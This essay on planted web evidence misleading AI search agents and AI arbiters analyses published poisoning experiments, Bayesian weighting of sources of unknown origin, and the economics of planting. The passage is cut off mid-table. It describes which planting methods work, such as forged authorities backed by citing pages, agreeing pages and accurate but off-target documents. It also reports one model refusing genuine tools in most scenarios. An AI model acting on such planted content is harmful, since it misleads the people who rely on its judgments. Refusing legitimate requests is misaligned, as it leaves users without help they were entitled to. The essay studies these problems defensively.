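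Where an agent encounters a claim also matters. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, placing a claim in a listing barely changed the listing's chances of a high ranking, or even lowered them. Support for the listing had more effect when it came through the agent's search tool. When the search returned nothing, the chances stayed near their original level for most models, so the effect came from the text found rather than the act of searching. Similarly, an arbiter may give little weight to a roofer's statement in a pleading that the membrane withstands frost, but more weight to the same statement on a page it seems to have found for itself.

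An accurate page can mislead a search agent if it answers a slightly different question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, slightly rewrote benchmark questions so that their answers changed, and planted accurate documents that answered the rewritten versions. Search agents given the original questions sometimes took their answers from these documents. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average over 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. The effect was stronger when the documents appeared later in the search or looked more like a direct answer.

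The average drop is much smaller than the drops caused by false pages, but this kind of planting is harder to object to. The roofer could publish a genuine freezer test of the membrane's 2022 formula when the crew had used the older one. Every sentence on the page would be true, so it would be hard to accuse the roofer of forgery. The arbiter would have to notice that the page describes a different product from the one the crew used.

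### Answers that move without changing sides

A success rate doesn't count cases in which a planted page affects the answer without winning the recommendation. To find these, Chen, Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score each answer from 0 (it matched a reference answer) to 1 (it did everything the planter wanted). They then subtracted the score of the same model's answer to the same question with nothing planted. They called a case a silent shift if the planting counted as a failure but the difference was at least 0.3.

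Among the failed cases, silent shifts occurred in 15.0% of those with a forged authority and pages citing it, 9.6% of those with a forged authority alone, and 8.8% of those with three agreeing pages. The rate was about 2.5 to 2.7% for hidden text and misleading search extracts. Those two methods hardly ever worked, so their rate probably shows roughly how often an answer shifts by chance. The visible pages had a clear effect beyond that.

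In a shopping question, a silent shift might mean that the agent mentions the invented product favourably but recommends something else. A similar shift is enough for the roofer, who wins if the frost question stays in doubt.

Planted pages can also stop an agent from answering. Wang, Liu and colleagues developed forgeries by repeatedly testing them on agents and keeping the types that worked best. Many of these forgeries led the agent to detect contradictions among its sources and decline to answer. The researchers class this as a less severe failure than accepting the forgery, but in a dispute, failing to answer can decide the outcome.

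Models were poor at judging how much planted pages had damaged their own answers. On SearchGEO's consumer technology questions, models that had recommended an invented product gave their own answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1. GPT-5.4-mini, which was not told about the planting, gave the same answers 0.30. When the planting had failed, the two scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.75. An arbiter's confidence in its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nobody misled it.

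### Differences between models

In SearchGEO, the choice of model mattered more than the subject or the method of planting. The table shows eight of the 13 models, with success averaged over all six methods.

| Model | Planting succeeded | Average searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 4.9 |
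| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 2.7 |

The averages include the hidden-text methods that almost never worked, so they understate the risk from visible pages. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average is 9.1%, for example, but its rate for an authority backed by pages citing it is 31.8%.

Models that searched more were not more resistant to planted pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the rest. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, and Chen, Ren and colleagues infer that it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. That works well for questions about antivirus software, where training data covers the main products and a model can ignore a newcomer, but it would help much less with questions about an obscure roofing membrane.

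A further test supports this worry, because the model that had seemed almost immune to planted pages on familiar subjects accepted nearly everything on an unfamiliar one. The researchers asked about add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, in ten scenarios involving tasks with real consequences, such as booking travel or running a payroll. When three planted pages agreed, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented skill in all ten and supplied the command to install it. In a set of 18 scenarios covering OpenClaw and two similar systems, it accepted 17 invented skills, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

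Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every invented skill, but it also rejected genuine things. When the OpenClaw search results contained nothing planted, it dismissed OpenClaw itself or the idea of using one of its skills in eight of the ten scenarios, and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer in all ten.

This over-rejection may be quite narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not dismiss the genuine product in three similar questions about another AI assistant or in eight about ordinary developer tools. It also seems to depend on the stakes. When the researchers changed four of the scenarios so that the skill would only read information, the model stopped dismissing OpenClaw, though it still gave no useful answer in three of them.

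An arbiter with the same tendency would disadvantage any party whose honest evidence looks unusual. The homeowner may have found the only laboratory that ever froze this membrane, a two-person firm with a plain website. A model that treats unfamiliar sources as fabricated would throw out the best evidence in the case, but would still score very well on a test of planted pages. Tests of arbiters therefore need genuine but obscure sources as well as false ones.

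Results also varied by subject. Across the 13 models, three agreeing pages succeeded in 42.0% of the legal cases and 38.5% of the consumer technology cases, but only 10.5% in finance and 8.4% in health. The legal questions were about how to do something, which left room to recommend a service, so the 42.0% figure doesn't mean that models are easily misled about the law. Models may also have firmer knowledge of standard medical and financial advice.

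The larger or newer model in a family is not safer in every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled less often overall than the two Flash models, but in about 20 cases in each comparison, it was misled and the Flash model was not. The software around a model also affects how often it is misled. Running Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw's standard setup raised the success rate of forged authority from 27.3% to 59.1%, while the same change lowered it from 22.7% to 11.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers did not establish which part of the setup was responsible.

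The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all the models named here and may well resist planted pages better. But in these tests, more capable models were not reliably more resistant. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable of the three models that Zhu and colleagues used in their open-source agents, yet in one of the two systems it adopted the false conclusion more often than the other two models, in 60% of reports.

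The same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had already recognised those documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept a document for the experiment only if it and four other models with search had each checked the document and found it misleading. When asked whether a document was true, the model looked for confirmation and found none, but it used the same kind of document when it came across one while researching a topic.

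## How much weight should a source of unknown origin get?

An arbiter that can't tell whether somebody planted a page doesn't have to choose between accepting the page and ignoring it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, allows for anything in between:

odds after seeing the page = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the page is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 12 is fairly strong support, a ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

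### One page about frost

Let F be the homeowner's claim that the membrane cracks in frost. The arbiter looks on a roofers' forum and finds an anonymous page that reports cracks. Its weight depends on three probabilities:

- **a** is the chance that a genuine author has posted such a page if F is true.
- **b** is the chance that a genuine author has posted one if F is false, for example because a roofer blamed frost for his own poor work.
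- **p** is the chance that the homeowner has planted such a page where the arbiter will find it. For now, p is the same whether F is true or false.

If F is true, the arbiter finds a page in two cases. Either the homeowner planted one, which has probability p, or the homeowner didn't but a genuine author posted one, which has probability (1 − p)a. The same reasoning with b covers the case in which F is false, so:

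likelihood ratio = [p + (1 − p)a] / [p + (1 − p)b]

Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.05, figures invented for illustration. If nobody plants pages, the ratio is 0.6/0.05 = 12, and an arbiter that started with even odds should consider F 92% likely. If p is 0.3, the ratio is 0.72/0.335, or about 2.15, and F is only 68% likely. The ratio falls because the risk of planting raises the chance of finding a page much more if F is false (from 5% to 33.5%) than if F is true (from 60% to 72%).

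Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, measure a source's reliability in a similar way. They divide the chance of a false report by the chance of a true one and subtract the result from 1. A source that reports at random scores 0, and one that never makes a false report scores 1. On this measure, the risk of planting lowers the forum page's score from 0.92 to 0.53.

The same risk matters more when genuine pages are scarce. Suppose the membrane is so obscure that a genuine page about cracks appears only 10% of the time if F is true and 0.83% of the time if F is false. Without planting, the ratio is still 12. With p at 0.3, it drops to about 1.2, because nearly every page the arbiter could find would be planted. This is an example of the data-void problem, and it probably describes a little-known roofing product better than the first example does.

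The formula treats F as either true or false. It also assumes that the arbiter can't tell a planted page from a genuine one by reading it, and that the roofer isn't planting pages too.

### Three pages that agree

Suppose the arbiter also checks a home-repair site and a surveyors' blog, and finds a report of cracks on each. If the three pages are independent and nobody plants anything, their ratios multiply to 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728, which makes F almost certain. But a homeowner who is willing to plant one page can easily plant three. If the homeowner plants pages in all three places or in none, the ratio becomes:

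[p + (1 − p)a³] / [p + (1 − p)b³]

With p at 0.3, this is about 1.5, and the probability of F is 60%. The arbiter was more confident after reading only the first page.

| Chance that the homeowner planted pages (p) | Ratio after one page | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 144 | 1,728 |
| 1% | 10.2 | 29.4 | 22.1 |
| 5% | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

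Confidence falls because genuine authors rarely cover all three places. Even if F is true, they do so only 22% of the time (0.6³), while a planter always does, so each additional page that agrees makes planting more likely. The probability that the homeowner planted pages rises from 30% to 57% after one page and 80% after three. With these values of a and b, three pages are weaker evidence than one whenever p is above about 3%.

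This result also assumes that genuine authors write independently of each other and are equally likely to post in each place, and that the arbiter keeps track of every place it checked, including any where it found nothing. The most important assumption is that a single planter is responsible for all three pages or for none. If three unconnected people each had a 30% chance of planting one page, the ratio would be 2.15³, or about 9.9, and the extra pages would help the homeowner.

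Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police identity parades. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that witnesses at an unbiased parade pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that a few parades are biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that witnesses at these parades pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of parades are biased, and guilt and innocence start out equally likely, confidence in guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

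Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish rule. The Sanhedrin, a court that had 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Their calculations suggest that such a rule would have reduced false convictions considerably if a small share of trials were biased.

An arbiter shouldn't copy the rule, though, because a biased parade happens by accident, while a planter can adapt. Suppose the arbiter finds reports of cracks in two of the three places and nothing in the third. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives a general formula for combining positive and negative reports. With these numbers, the ratio is 12 × 12 × (0.4/0.95), or about 61. The mixed result is far stronger evidence than the unanimous one, but only because the planter in the model always puts reports in all three places, and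 a homeowner who knew how the arbiter reasoned would leave one out.

The roofer could also exploit the arbiter's suspicion. If the homeowner has found one genuine report of cracks, the roofer could plant two clumsy fakes beside it, so that all three look as if the homeowner planted them. An arbiter that discounts sources simply because they agree would then penalise the homeowner for pages the roofer planted.

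How suspicious an arbiter should be of agreement among sources depends on how the agreement could have come about. If twenty weather stations all recorded frost on the same night, that is good evidence of frost, because their readings tend to agree anyway and neither party could easily have tampered with them. If three anonymous posts about an obscure membrane all appeared in the month before the claim, the arbiter has a reason to find out who wrote them.

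### When planting depends on the truth

So far the homeowner has been equally likely to plant pages whether F is true or false. This is reasonable if the homeowner doesn't know why the roof leaked. But suppose the homeowner has privately had a piece of the membrane tested. If it cracked, the test report is good evidence and there is little need for fake pages. If it didn't, planting may be the only way to win. Let the chance of planting be 0.05 if F is true and 0.7 if F is false:

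[0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6] / [0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05] = 0.62/0.715 ≈ 0.87

The page now counts slightly against the claim it supports, lowering the probability of F from 50% to 46%. Three agreeing pages lower it to 27%. Gunn and colleagues describe a similar effect in an example about testing where Roman pots were made. Some pots have contaminated clay, which spoils the test. If 80% of contaminated pots are British, a long run of suspiciously uniform test results eventually shows only that the pot is contaminated, which leaves an 80% chance that it is British.

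An arbiter would need good grounds to treat a page as evidence against the party it supports. In this example, homeowners with a false claim would have to plant pages more than 60% of the time before the ratio fell below 1. Homeowners with a true claim might instead plant more often, since someone who has watched the membrane crack may be keener to spread the news than someone who is bluffing. If the two planting rates are swapped, the ratio is about 9. Both rates also depend on how the arbiter treats the pages it finds, because that affects a party's willingness to plant them.

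### Working out whether pages share an origin

The difference between 1,728 and 1.5 comes from whether the three pages have separate origins. Bovens and Hartmann use the example of a murder in which the evidence points to the butler to show two ways that agreement between witnesses can lose its value. In the first, the witnesses have met and agreed on a story. In the second, which can happen without dishonesty, all of them saw only that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, and two of them guessed the rest and reported their guesses as facts.

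Shared mistakes are often the best sign that sources have a common origin. A question usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sources will often both give the correct answer but will seldom give the same wrong one. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for detecting copies based on this idea.

They tested the method on online bookshops' lists of authors, and their settings show how much stronger a sign of copying a shared error can be than a shared correct answer. Suppose each shop is wrong about 20% of books, and each book has 100 equally likely wrong answers. Two independent shops will give the same wrong answer for only one book in 2,500. If one shop copies 80% of its entries from the other, they will do so for 16% of books, 400 times as often. Copying makes a shared correct answer only 1.2 times as likely.

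The method then reduces the vote of any source that is probably a copy. If three sources give the same answer and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked by copying, together they count as about 2.1 votes. Dong and colleagues used data covering 877 bookshops and 1,263 books, and compared the results with the covers of 100 of the books. Taking the most common answer gave the right authors for 71% of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89%.

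They also tested the method against deliberate falsification in a simulation with 25 ordinary sources. Even 1,000 false sources couldn't overturn one true fact if they copied one another. But six were enough when they filled in half of their other entries at random, which made them look independent. Four were enough when one source was accurate about everything else and the others copied most of its entries. Overturning five facts at once took more than 700 such sources, but a disputant may need to overturn only one fact. A homeowner who builds a few websites about roofing that are accurate except about this membrane would be hard to catch with this method.

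The method also needs many facts to compare. Two shops may list hundreds of the same books, while two posts about a membrane may share only four or five details. An arbiter can still look for odd mistakes that the posts share. If both date the product's change of formula to 2021 instead of 2022, they probably have a common source, but the mistake doesn't show whether that source is the homeowner or, for example, a misprint in a trade magazine.

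Grouping pages by publisher catches simpler cases. In their GPE benchmark, Wang and colleagues link 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers, merging names and addresses that belong to the same publisher. This grouping would show that three articles came from one media company, but not that the homeowner paid three separate bloggers.

Variety among sources is a poor substitute for independence. Search agents give more weight to planted pages that imitate different kinds of source, even though one person can write a forum post, a news story and a technical report in an afternoon. Even among honest sources, variety doesn't always help. Claveau and Grenier recount that some philosophers claimed to have proved that varied evidence gives a hypothesis more support, but that Bovens and Hartmann's results later cast doubt on this.

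Agreement between sources can be more convincing when they share a strange detail. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an unlikely story from several independent witnesses can warrant more confidence than a likely one. If three owners who have never met all report that the cracks form a ring around the roof drain, they are unlikely to have each invented that detail. But if they could have been in contact, the detail adds little, because someone planting sources can put it on every page.

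### Signs of a genuine source, and how to forge them

A sign that a source is genuine is useful only to the extent that planted pages lack it. Suppose half the genuine pages about the membrane date from before the dispute, but a planter can fake an early date only 2% of the time. With the other numbers as before and p at 0.3, a page with an early date has a ratio of about 9.2 instead of 2.15. A later page still has a ratio of 1.6, so an arbiter that excluded all later pages would lose some evidence. If planters could fake early dates half the time, the arbiter would learn nothing from the date.

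Whoever controls a page can put any date on it. A copy in a public web archive is much better evidence, provided the archived version contains the disputed sentence. Otherwise, a planter could have bought an old page and added the sentence later. An early date is also less reassuring if the author could have foreseen the dispute, as a manufacturer often can.

A statement that harms its author deserves extra weight, as when a manufacturer warns customers that its membrane cracks below −10 °C. US federal courts admit some second-hand statements for this reason if the speaker can't testify. But the arbiter has to establish who wrote the statement and what they want. The homeowner could invent a "former employee" of the manufacturer, or a competitor could pose as a disappointed installer. Even a real manufacturer may gain by admitting that its old formula cracked if it now sells a new one.

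*Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that a source with an interest in the outcome isn't necessarily false, and that the problem arises when a system presents it as independent. The roofer's supplier, for example, may have the most accurate data on the membrane. The arbiter can use that data as long as the decision mentions the supplier's connection to the roofer.

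If a page refers to an original document, such as a numbered laboratory report, the arbiter can try to get it. It should contact the laboratory using details found elsewhere, because a link on the page may lead to a forged copy or a fake laboratory. This check is worth doing because a genuine document with one altered number is among the most effective kinds of planted evidence. A matching original proves only that the page quotes the report accurately. The report may still cover the wrong product or be atypical of the test results.

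A source with a lot to lose from a damaged reputation is expensive to corrupt. Suppose a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered, and discovery would lose a testing laboratory $2 million in business. The laboratory's expected loss from issuing one is $200,000, far more than anyone would pay to win a $50,000 dispute. An anonymous blogger would lose nothing. However, a planter can exploit another source's reputation by imitating its website or buying an advertisement that looks like an article. An organisation's reputation may also fail to deter one of its employees, as the altered map of Myrnohrad suggests. A good record is not enough if the source has nothing to lose. The accurate falsifiers in Dong and colleagues' simulation had excellent records on every subject but one.

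The best combinations of signs would require several different forgeries. Faking an archived copy from 2020, a laboratory's confirmation of the report and an invoice for the test would take a planter much more work than faking three features of the same web page.

### Can an arbiter know the risk of planting?

One objection is that nobody knows p. Courts don't publish figures on how often homeowners plant pages about roofing products, and successful planters don't report themselves. The numbers a and b are guesses too, so a likelihood ratio of 2.15 could make a hunch look precise.

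Estimating an unknown source's trustworthiness from its own reports doesn't settle how much weight to give it. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, examined two models in which a simulated reasoner trusts a source more when its reports fit what the reasoner already believes, and less when they don't. After ten reports, both models were about as accurate as a reasoner that never changed its initial trust. None of the three could recognise a consistent liar if it started out mildly trusting and knew nothing else about the question. An arbiter that judged pages this way and already favoured the roofer would also distrust the homeowner's pages and become still more confident in the roofer.

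Merdes and colleagues contrast this with checking a source's past reports against known outcomes, as doctors can do with a pregnancy test. An institution that runs an AI arbiter could do something similar by investigating who wrote a random sample of web pages from closed cases. The share found to be forged would be better than a guess, but it would be a minimum, because investigators would miss the best forgeries, and it could become out of date as parties learned how the arbiter works.

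An arbiter that refuses to estimate p and takes pages at face value is in effect setting p to zero, which is probably worse than a rough estimate. Even a rough estimate removes most of the error. For three agreeing pages, raising p from zero to 1% lowers the ratio from 1,728 to 22, while raising it from 10% to 30% lowers the ratio only from 2.9 to 1.5.

The arbiter often needs only a range for p. If p is between 5% and 30%, one page raises the probability of F from 50% to between 68% and 86%. Either figure is enough if the homeowner has to show that F is more likely than not. If the other evidence had left F at 25%, the page would raise it above 50% only if p were below about 18%, and the arbiter could say that the decision depends on this. Haenni and Hartmann propose a more formal way to express such uncertainty, giving each hypothesis a lower and an upper figure, with the gap between them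 showing how much the reasoner doesn't know.

### Honest sources that nobody has heard of

Even a good estimate of p can lead to unfair results. Some true facts appear only on small websites, and the homeowner's best evidence may be the freezer test on the two-person laboratory's site. If the arbiter applies the ratio of 1.2 from the example with few genuine pages, that test will hardly affect the decision. The manufacturer can afford a famous laboratory and a press office.

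A ratio close to 1 means only that the page hasn't settled the question, not that the arbiter considers the small laboratory dishonest. But this won't much help the homeowner, who bears the burden of proof. It is also somewhat unfair to discount an honest person's evidence because others in the same position have cheated.

A better reply is that the arbiter should investigate when the ratio is low, not just give the page less weight. Suppose someone phones the laboratory to ask for its raw measurements and photos, a check that a genuine source would pass 90% of the time and a planted one 10% of the time. If the laboratory passes, the ratio rises from 1.2 to about 2.6, and the probability of F from 55% to 73%. The check takes perhaps an hour, which is reasonable in a $50,000 case but may not be in a dispute over $300. In small cases, some honest parties will probably lose because checking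 their evidence would cost more than the dispute is worth.

An arbiter that looks for fame or a polished website is relying on only indirect evidence of honesty, which richer parties can buy. Even a small laboratory can show its measurements, explain its method and name the person who did the test. Schuster and colleagues, who found that language models favour governments and newspapers over individuals, regard trust in institutions as generally good. But they warn that lobbyists can influence institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official view. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. Preferring an individual to a large institution was reasonable in that case, because Oppenheimer knew the subject.

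## Does planting still pay when the arbiter expects it?

Planting costs money, so a party has to decide whether the better chance of winning is worth the price. Suppose a set of planted pages costs $500, a generous figure given that Liu and colleagues bought 13 posts for $14. In the $50,000 roof dispute, planting pays if:

increase in the chance of winning × $50,000 > $500

Planting pays if it raises a party's chance of winning by more than one percentage point. This calculation does not include any moral reluctance, and it assumes that the party values a 1% chance of $50,000 at $500.

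### When both sides can plant

Suppose planting raises a party's chance of winning by 20 percentage points if the other side doesn't plant, and the two sets of planted pages cancel out if both do. That increase is worth $10,000, so a party that plants alone gains $9,500 after costs. The table compares each outcome with the one in which neither side plants.

| | Roofer doesn't plant | Roofer plants |
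|---|---|---|
| **Homeowner doesn't plant** | Both: $0 | Homeowner: −$10,000; roofer: +$9,500 |
| **Homeowner plants** | Homeowner: +$9,500; roofer: −$10,000 | Both: −$500 |

The homeowner and the roofer are in a prisoner's dilemma. Planting gets the homeowner $9,500 instead of nothing if the roofer doesn't plant, and reduces the homeowner's loss from $10,000 to $500 if the roofer does. The roofer faces the same choice, so both plant, and each ends up $500 poorer with the same chance of winning as before.

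Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, observed the same pattern among competing product pages on two AI search engines, though mostly with instructions aimed at the model. Puerto and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested honest rewriting of web pages and found that only three of 54 combinations of method and subject significantly improved a page's place among the citations. The best method moved a retail page up by about a third of a place, and this gain shrank towards zero as more pages used the method, partly because one page can rise in a ranking only if another falls. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, warns that tests with a single manipulator can't predict what happens once competitors respond. Most of the poisoning experiments described earlier had only one manipulator.

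The assumption that planting by both sides cancels out overstates the homeowner's chances, because the homeowner has the burden of proof and loses if the frost question stays in doubt. Suppose conflicting pages lower the homeowner's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If both plant, the homeowner is $5,500 worse off than if neither did, and the roofer is $4,500 better off. The homeowner would still have to plant to avoid losing $10,000, but the roofer would no longer want an agreement not to plant.

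The parties may also spend more than $500. In a standard model of such contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In a $50,000 dispute, each side would then spend $12,500, for a total of $25,000, and still have an even chance. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, find that two rivals who spend money to look better in a winner-take-all contest also waste half of what is at stake. Real disputants would probably stop sooner, because a few planted pages may be enough to fill the search results that the arbiter reads.

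People who expect to meet again can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two website owners who decide, round after round, whether to manipulate an AI search engine. If one does, both do so for ever after. Restraint lasts only if each owner values the next round, relative to the current one, at no less than:

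(gain from manipulating alone) / (gain from manipulating alone + loss when both manipulate)

With the numbers in the table, this is 9,500/10,000, or 0.95. A homeowner and a roofer who will probably never meet again fall far short of that. Two large companies with a steady stream of disputes might reach it, but Hu assumes that each side can see whether the other has cheated, and planters work in secret. Hu's website owners also share a loss when both succeed, because users stop trusting the results. In a dispute, the $50,000 stays the same, but the decision becomes less accurate.

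### When the arbiter discounts the source

An arbiter that expects planting can give less weight to the kinds of pages that are easy to plant. If it gives forum posts so little weight that a set of them adds only half a percentage point to the homeowner's chance of winning, a planted set is worth $250, less than the $500 it now costs. But a set of genuine posts by strangers whose roofs cracked also adds only half a point.

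The discount is also hard to maintain. Once planting stops, the remaining posts are honest and deserve more trust, but if the arbiter trusts them more, planting becomes worthwhile again.

Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, worked out how weakly a payment must depend on evidence that someone can fake. In their model, one person has a safe income and the other an uncertain one, like an insurer and a farmer. The insurer can see the harvest, but the farmer can pay to disguise its size. If hiding a dollar's worth of grain costs 30 cents, and the farmer owes 25 cents on each extra dollar of harvest, the farmer would lose money by hiding grain. In general, the best contract that prevents falsification keeps the payment flat over the poorest results, then raises it by less than a dollar for each extra dollar.

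Because faking is so cheap on the web, the same logic would restrict the arbiter severely. To make planting that costs $500 pointless, the arbiter could let plantable pages move the expected award by no more than $500, which means almost ignoring them. In Lacker and Weinberg's model, the parties can also agree on a sliding payment in advance, and only the farmer can tamper with the evidence. An arbiter usually has to decide the frost question for one side or the other, and an arbiter with search reads pages by both parties and by strangers.

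### How much weight to give evidence that people can inflate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model a decision-maker who relies on a figure that people can inflate, as when a search engine ranks websites. Each person has a true value and a gaming ability, which covers both skill at manipulation and willingness to do it. The more weight the decision-maker gives the figure, the more everyone inflates it, and those with the most gaming ability inflate it most. A high figure may therefore reflect a high true value or high gaming ability.

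The decision-maker could keep adjusting the weight until it matched the data. In the example, it settles at 0.7, whereas the right weight would be 1 if nobody gamed the figure. But the decision-maker does better by committing to a lower weight, such as 0.6. People then inflate the figure less, which makes it reliable enough to justify a weight of about 0.75. The decision-maker has to keep to the lower weight anyway, because raising it would lead people to inflate more again.

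The table applies their formula to this example, assuming that gaming ability is unrelated to true value. Errors are average squared errors, scaled so that ignoring the figure gives 100.

| How the decision-maker treats the figure | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 100 |
| Takes it at face value | 1 | 87 |
| Adjusts until the weight fits the data | 0.7 | 30 |
| Commits to a lower weight | 0.6 | 27 |

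Most of the improvement comes from expecting some gaming, and the commitment adds little, though Frankel and Kartik (2020) say it can add much more in other cases. Their slides on the model also show that the lower weight is always at least about 79% of the settled weight when gaming ability and true value are unrelated. So the model supports discounting the evidence moderately rather than discarding it.

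The commitment would be awkward for an arbiter, which would have to tell a losing homeowner that it gave the forum posts less weight than they deserved, to discourage planting in other people's cases. The model also includes no opposing party, and its outcomes change gradually, whereas a small change in the evidence can reverse an award.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) predicts that higher stakes make people's actions reveal more about their ability to game the system and less about what they would have done anyway. On this view, the same forum post is weaker evidence in a $5 million dispute than in a $500 one. The paper also finds that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. If more arbiters consult the same roofing forum, planting there becomes more valuable, and the forum may become a worse source for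 all of them.

Field evidence from a very different setting goes against the simple version of this prediction. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same test either to assess their schools or to get into a top university. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider when the test was used for admission, which fits the idea that wealthy families pay for preparation. But the admission scores also predicted students' university results better, perhaps because preparation teaches something useful. Planting a source adds no knowledge about the roof in dispute, so the prediction may be more accurate for planting, but this is still theory without field evidence from arbitration.

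Removing some of the planted pages can also encourage planting. Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that partly cleaning up a measure may attract more gaming because people trust the measure more. Suppose a planted post adds 4 points to the homeowner's chance. A filter then removes half of such posts, but the arbiter trusts the rest enough that each adds 12 points. A planted post now adds 6 points on average. In their model, this can happen when evaluations set a price, but not when they fill a fixed number of places by rank. Damages scaled to the strength of the evidence resemble a price, while an all-or-nothing award resembles a place, so the sliding award that Lacker and Weinberg's model supports could have this problem.

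### Raising the bar for everyone

An arbiter can also assume that everyone exaggerates, and demand stronger evidence than it would need if everyone were honest. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study a regulator who approves or rejects a product based on a test that the manufacturer can secretly cheat on, as carmakers have done with emissions tests. Cheating costs the manufacturer more the further the faked result is from the true one.

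Suppose a membrane must survive −10 °C, approval is worth $10,000 to its manufacturer, and faking each extra degree costs $2,000. The regulator can set the pass mark at −15 °C. The manufacturer of a membrane that survives −10 °C must then fake five degrees, which costs $10,000, so it just breaks even. If the membrane survives only −9 °C, faking the difference would cost $12,000, so the manufacturer gives up. Every good membrane passes and every bad one fails, but this works only because manufacturers fake the results of good membranes that can't survive −15 °C.

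If faking is cheaper, the best test has to approve some bad products at random, so that their manufacturers don't bother to fake a higher result. If faking is cheaper still, the test must also reject some good products, and if faking is free, the test is useless.

An arbiter can't easily copy this solution. It can hardly award $50,000 by lottery, and a higher bar would punish a truthful homeowner who refused to pad the evidence. More importantly, the test separates good products from bad ones because a bigger lie costs more, but a web page saying that the membrane cracks costs about the same whether or not the claim is true. A false page costs more mainly on well-documented subjects, where it has to compete with accurate pages, and there are few of those about an obscure membrane.

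The model in Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* comes closest to the situation of an AI arbiter. The arbiter in the model can decide on what it already believes or hear evidence from one or both parties, who can distort it at a cost. Each party distorts less when both give evidence than when only one does. The arbiter can then average the two accounts because it knows they err in opposite directions. This makes two-sided planting look less wasteful than it does in the contest model. But the parties in Emons and Fluet's model testify openly, while an arbiter with search may not know which pages come from the homeowner, which from the roofer and which from neither.

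### Who gains from planting

Wealth hardly matters when each side spends $500, but it matters if spending escalates, because a roofing company can risk $12,500 on web pages more easily than a homeowner with a ruined ceiling. Even without escalation, an honest party may have to pay to answer false pages. Gaming ability, as Frankel and Kartik use the term, includes willingness to cheat, so a system that rewards gaming ability also favours the less scrupulous party, whether rich or poor.

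A company with many similar disputes can spread the cost of planting sources across them. Suppose a roofing chain expects 200 disputes of $50,000 over the same membrane, or $10 million in total, and spends $10,000 on favourable pages. The campaign pays for itself if it raises the chain's chance of winning each dispute by a tenth of a percentage point. A homeowner who spent as much on one case would need a 20-point increase. The chain can also publish years ahead, so that its pages predate every dispute and pass a check on dates. This fits Hu's model, in which a one-time cost does less to deter players who care about the future. The chain may also learn from past awards which kinds of evidence the arbiter relied on.

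Knowing which model will arbitrate adds only a little to the expected gain from planting. Suppose planting adds 20 points with one model and nothing with another, and each is equally likely to be the arbiter. A party who doesn't know which it will face gains $4,500 on average by planting anyway. A party who knows can save the $500 cost of planting when it would be useless, which raises the average to $4,750. Knowing the model is more useful for rehearsal, because a party with access to the same model can test many drafts against it and publish the one that works best.

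These advantages follow from the arithmetic and from what experiments found about models, not from records of who has won real arbitrations.

### Can penalties deter it?

Perez-Richet and Skreta count expected fines as part of the cost of falsification, so a penalty could make up for the low price of a web page. Let q be the chance that the arbiter proves the planting before it decides. The pages then do the planter no good, and the planter pays a penalty F. For a lone planter, planting stops paying when:

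(1 − q) × $10,000 − $500 − q × F ≤ 0

| Chance of proof | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $180,000 |
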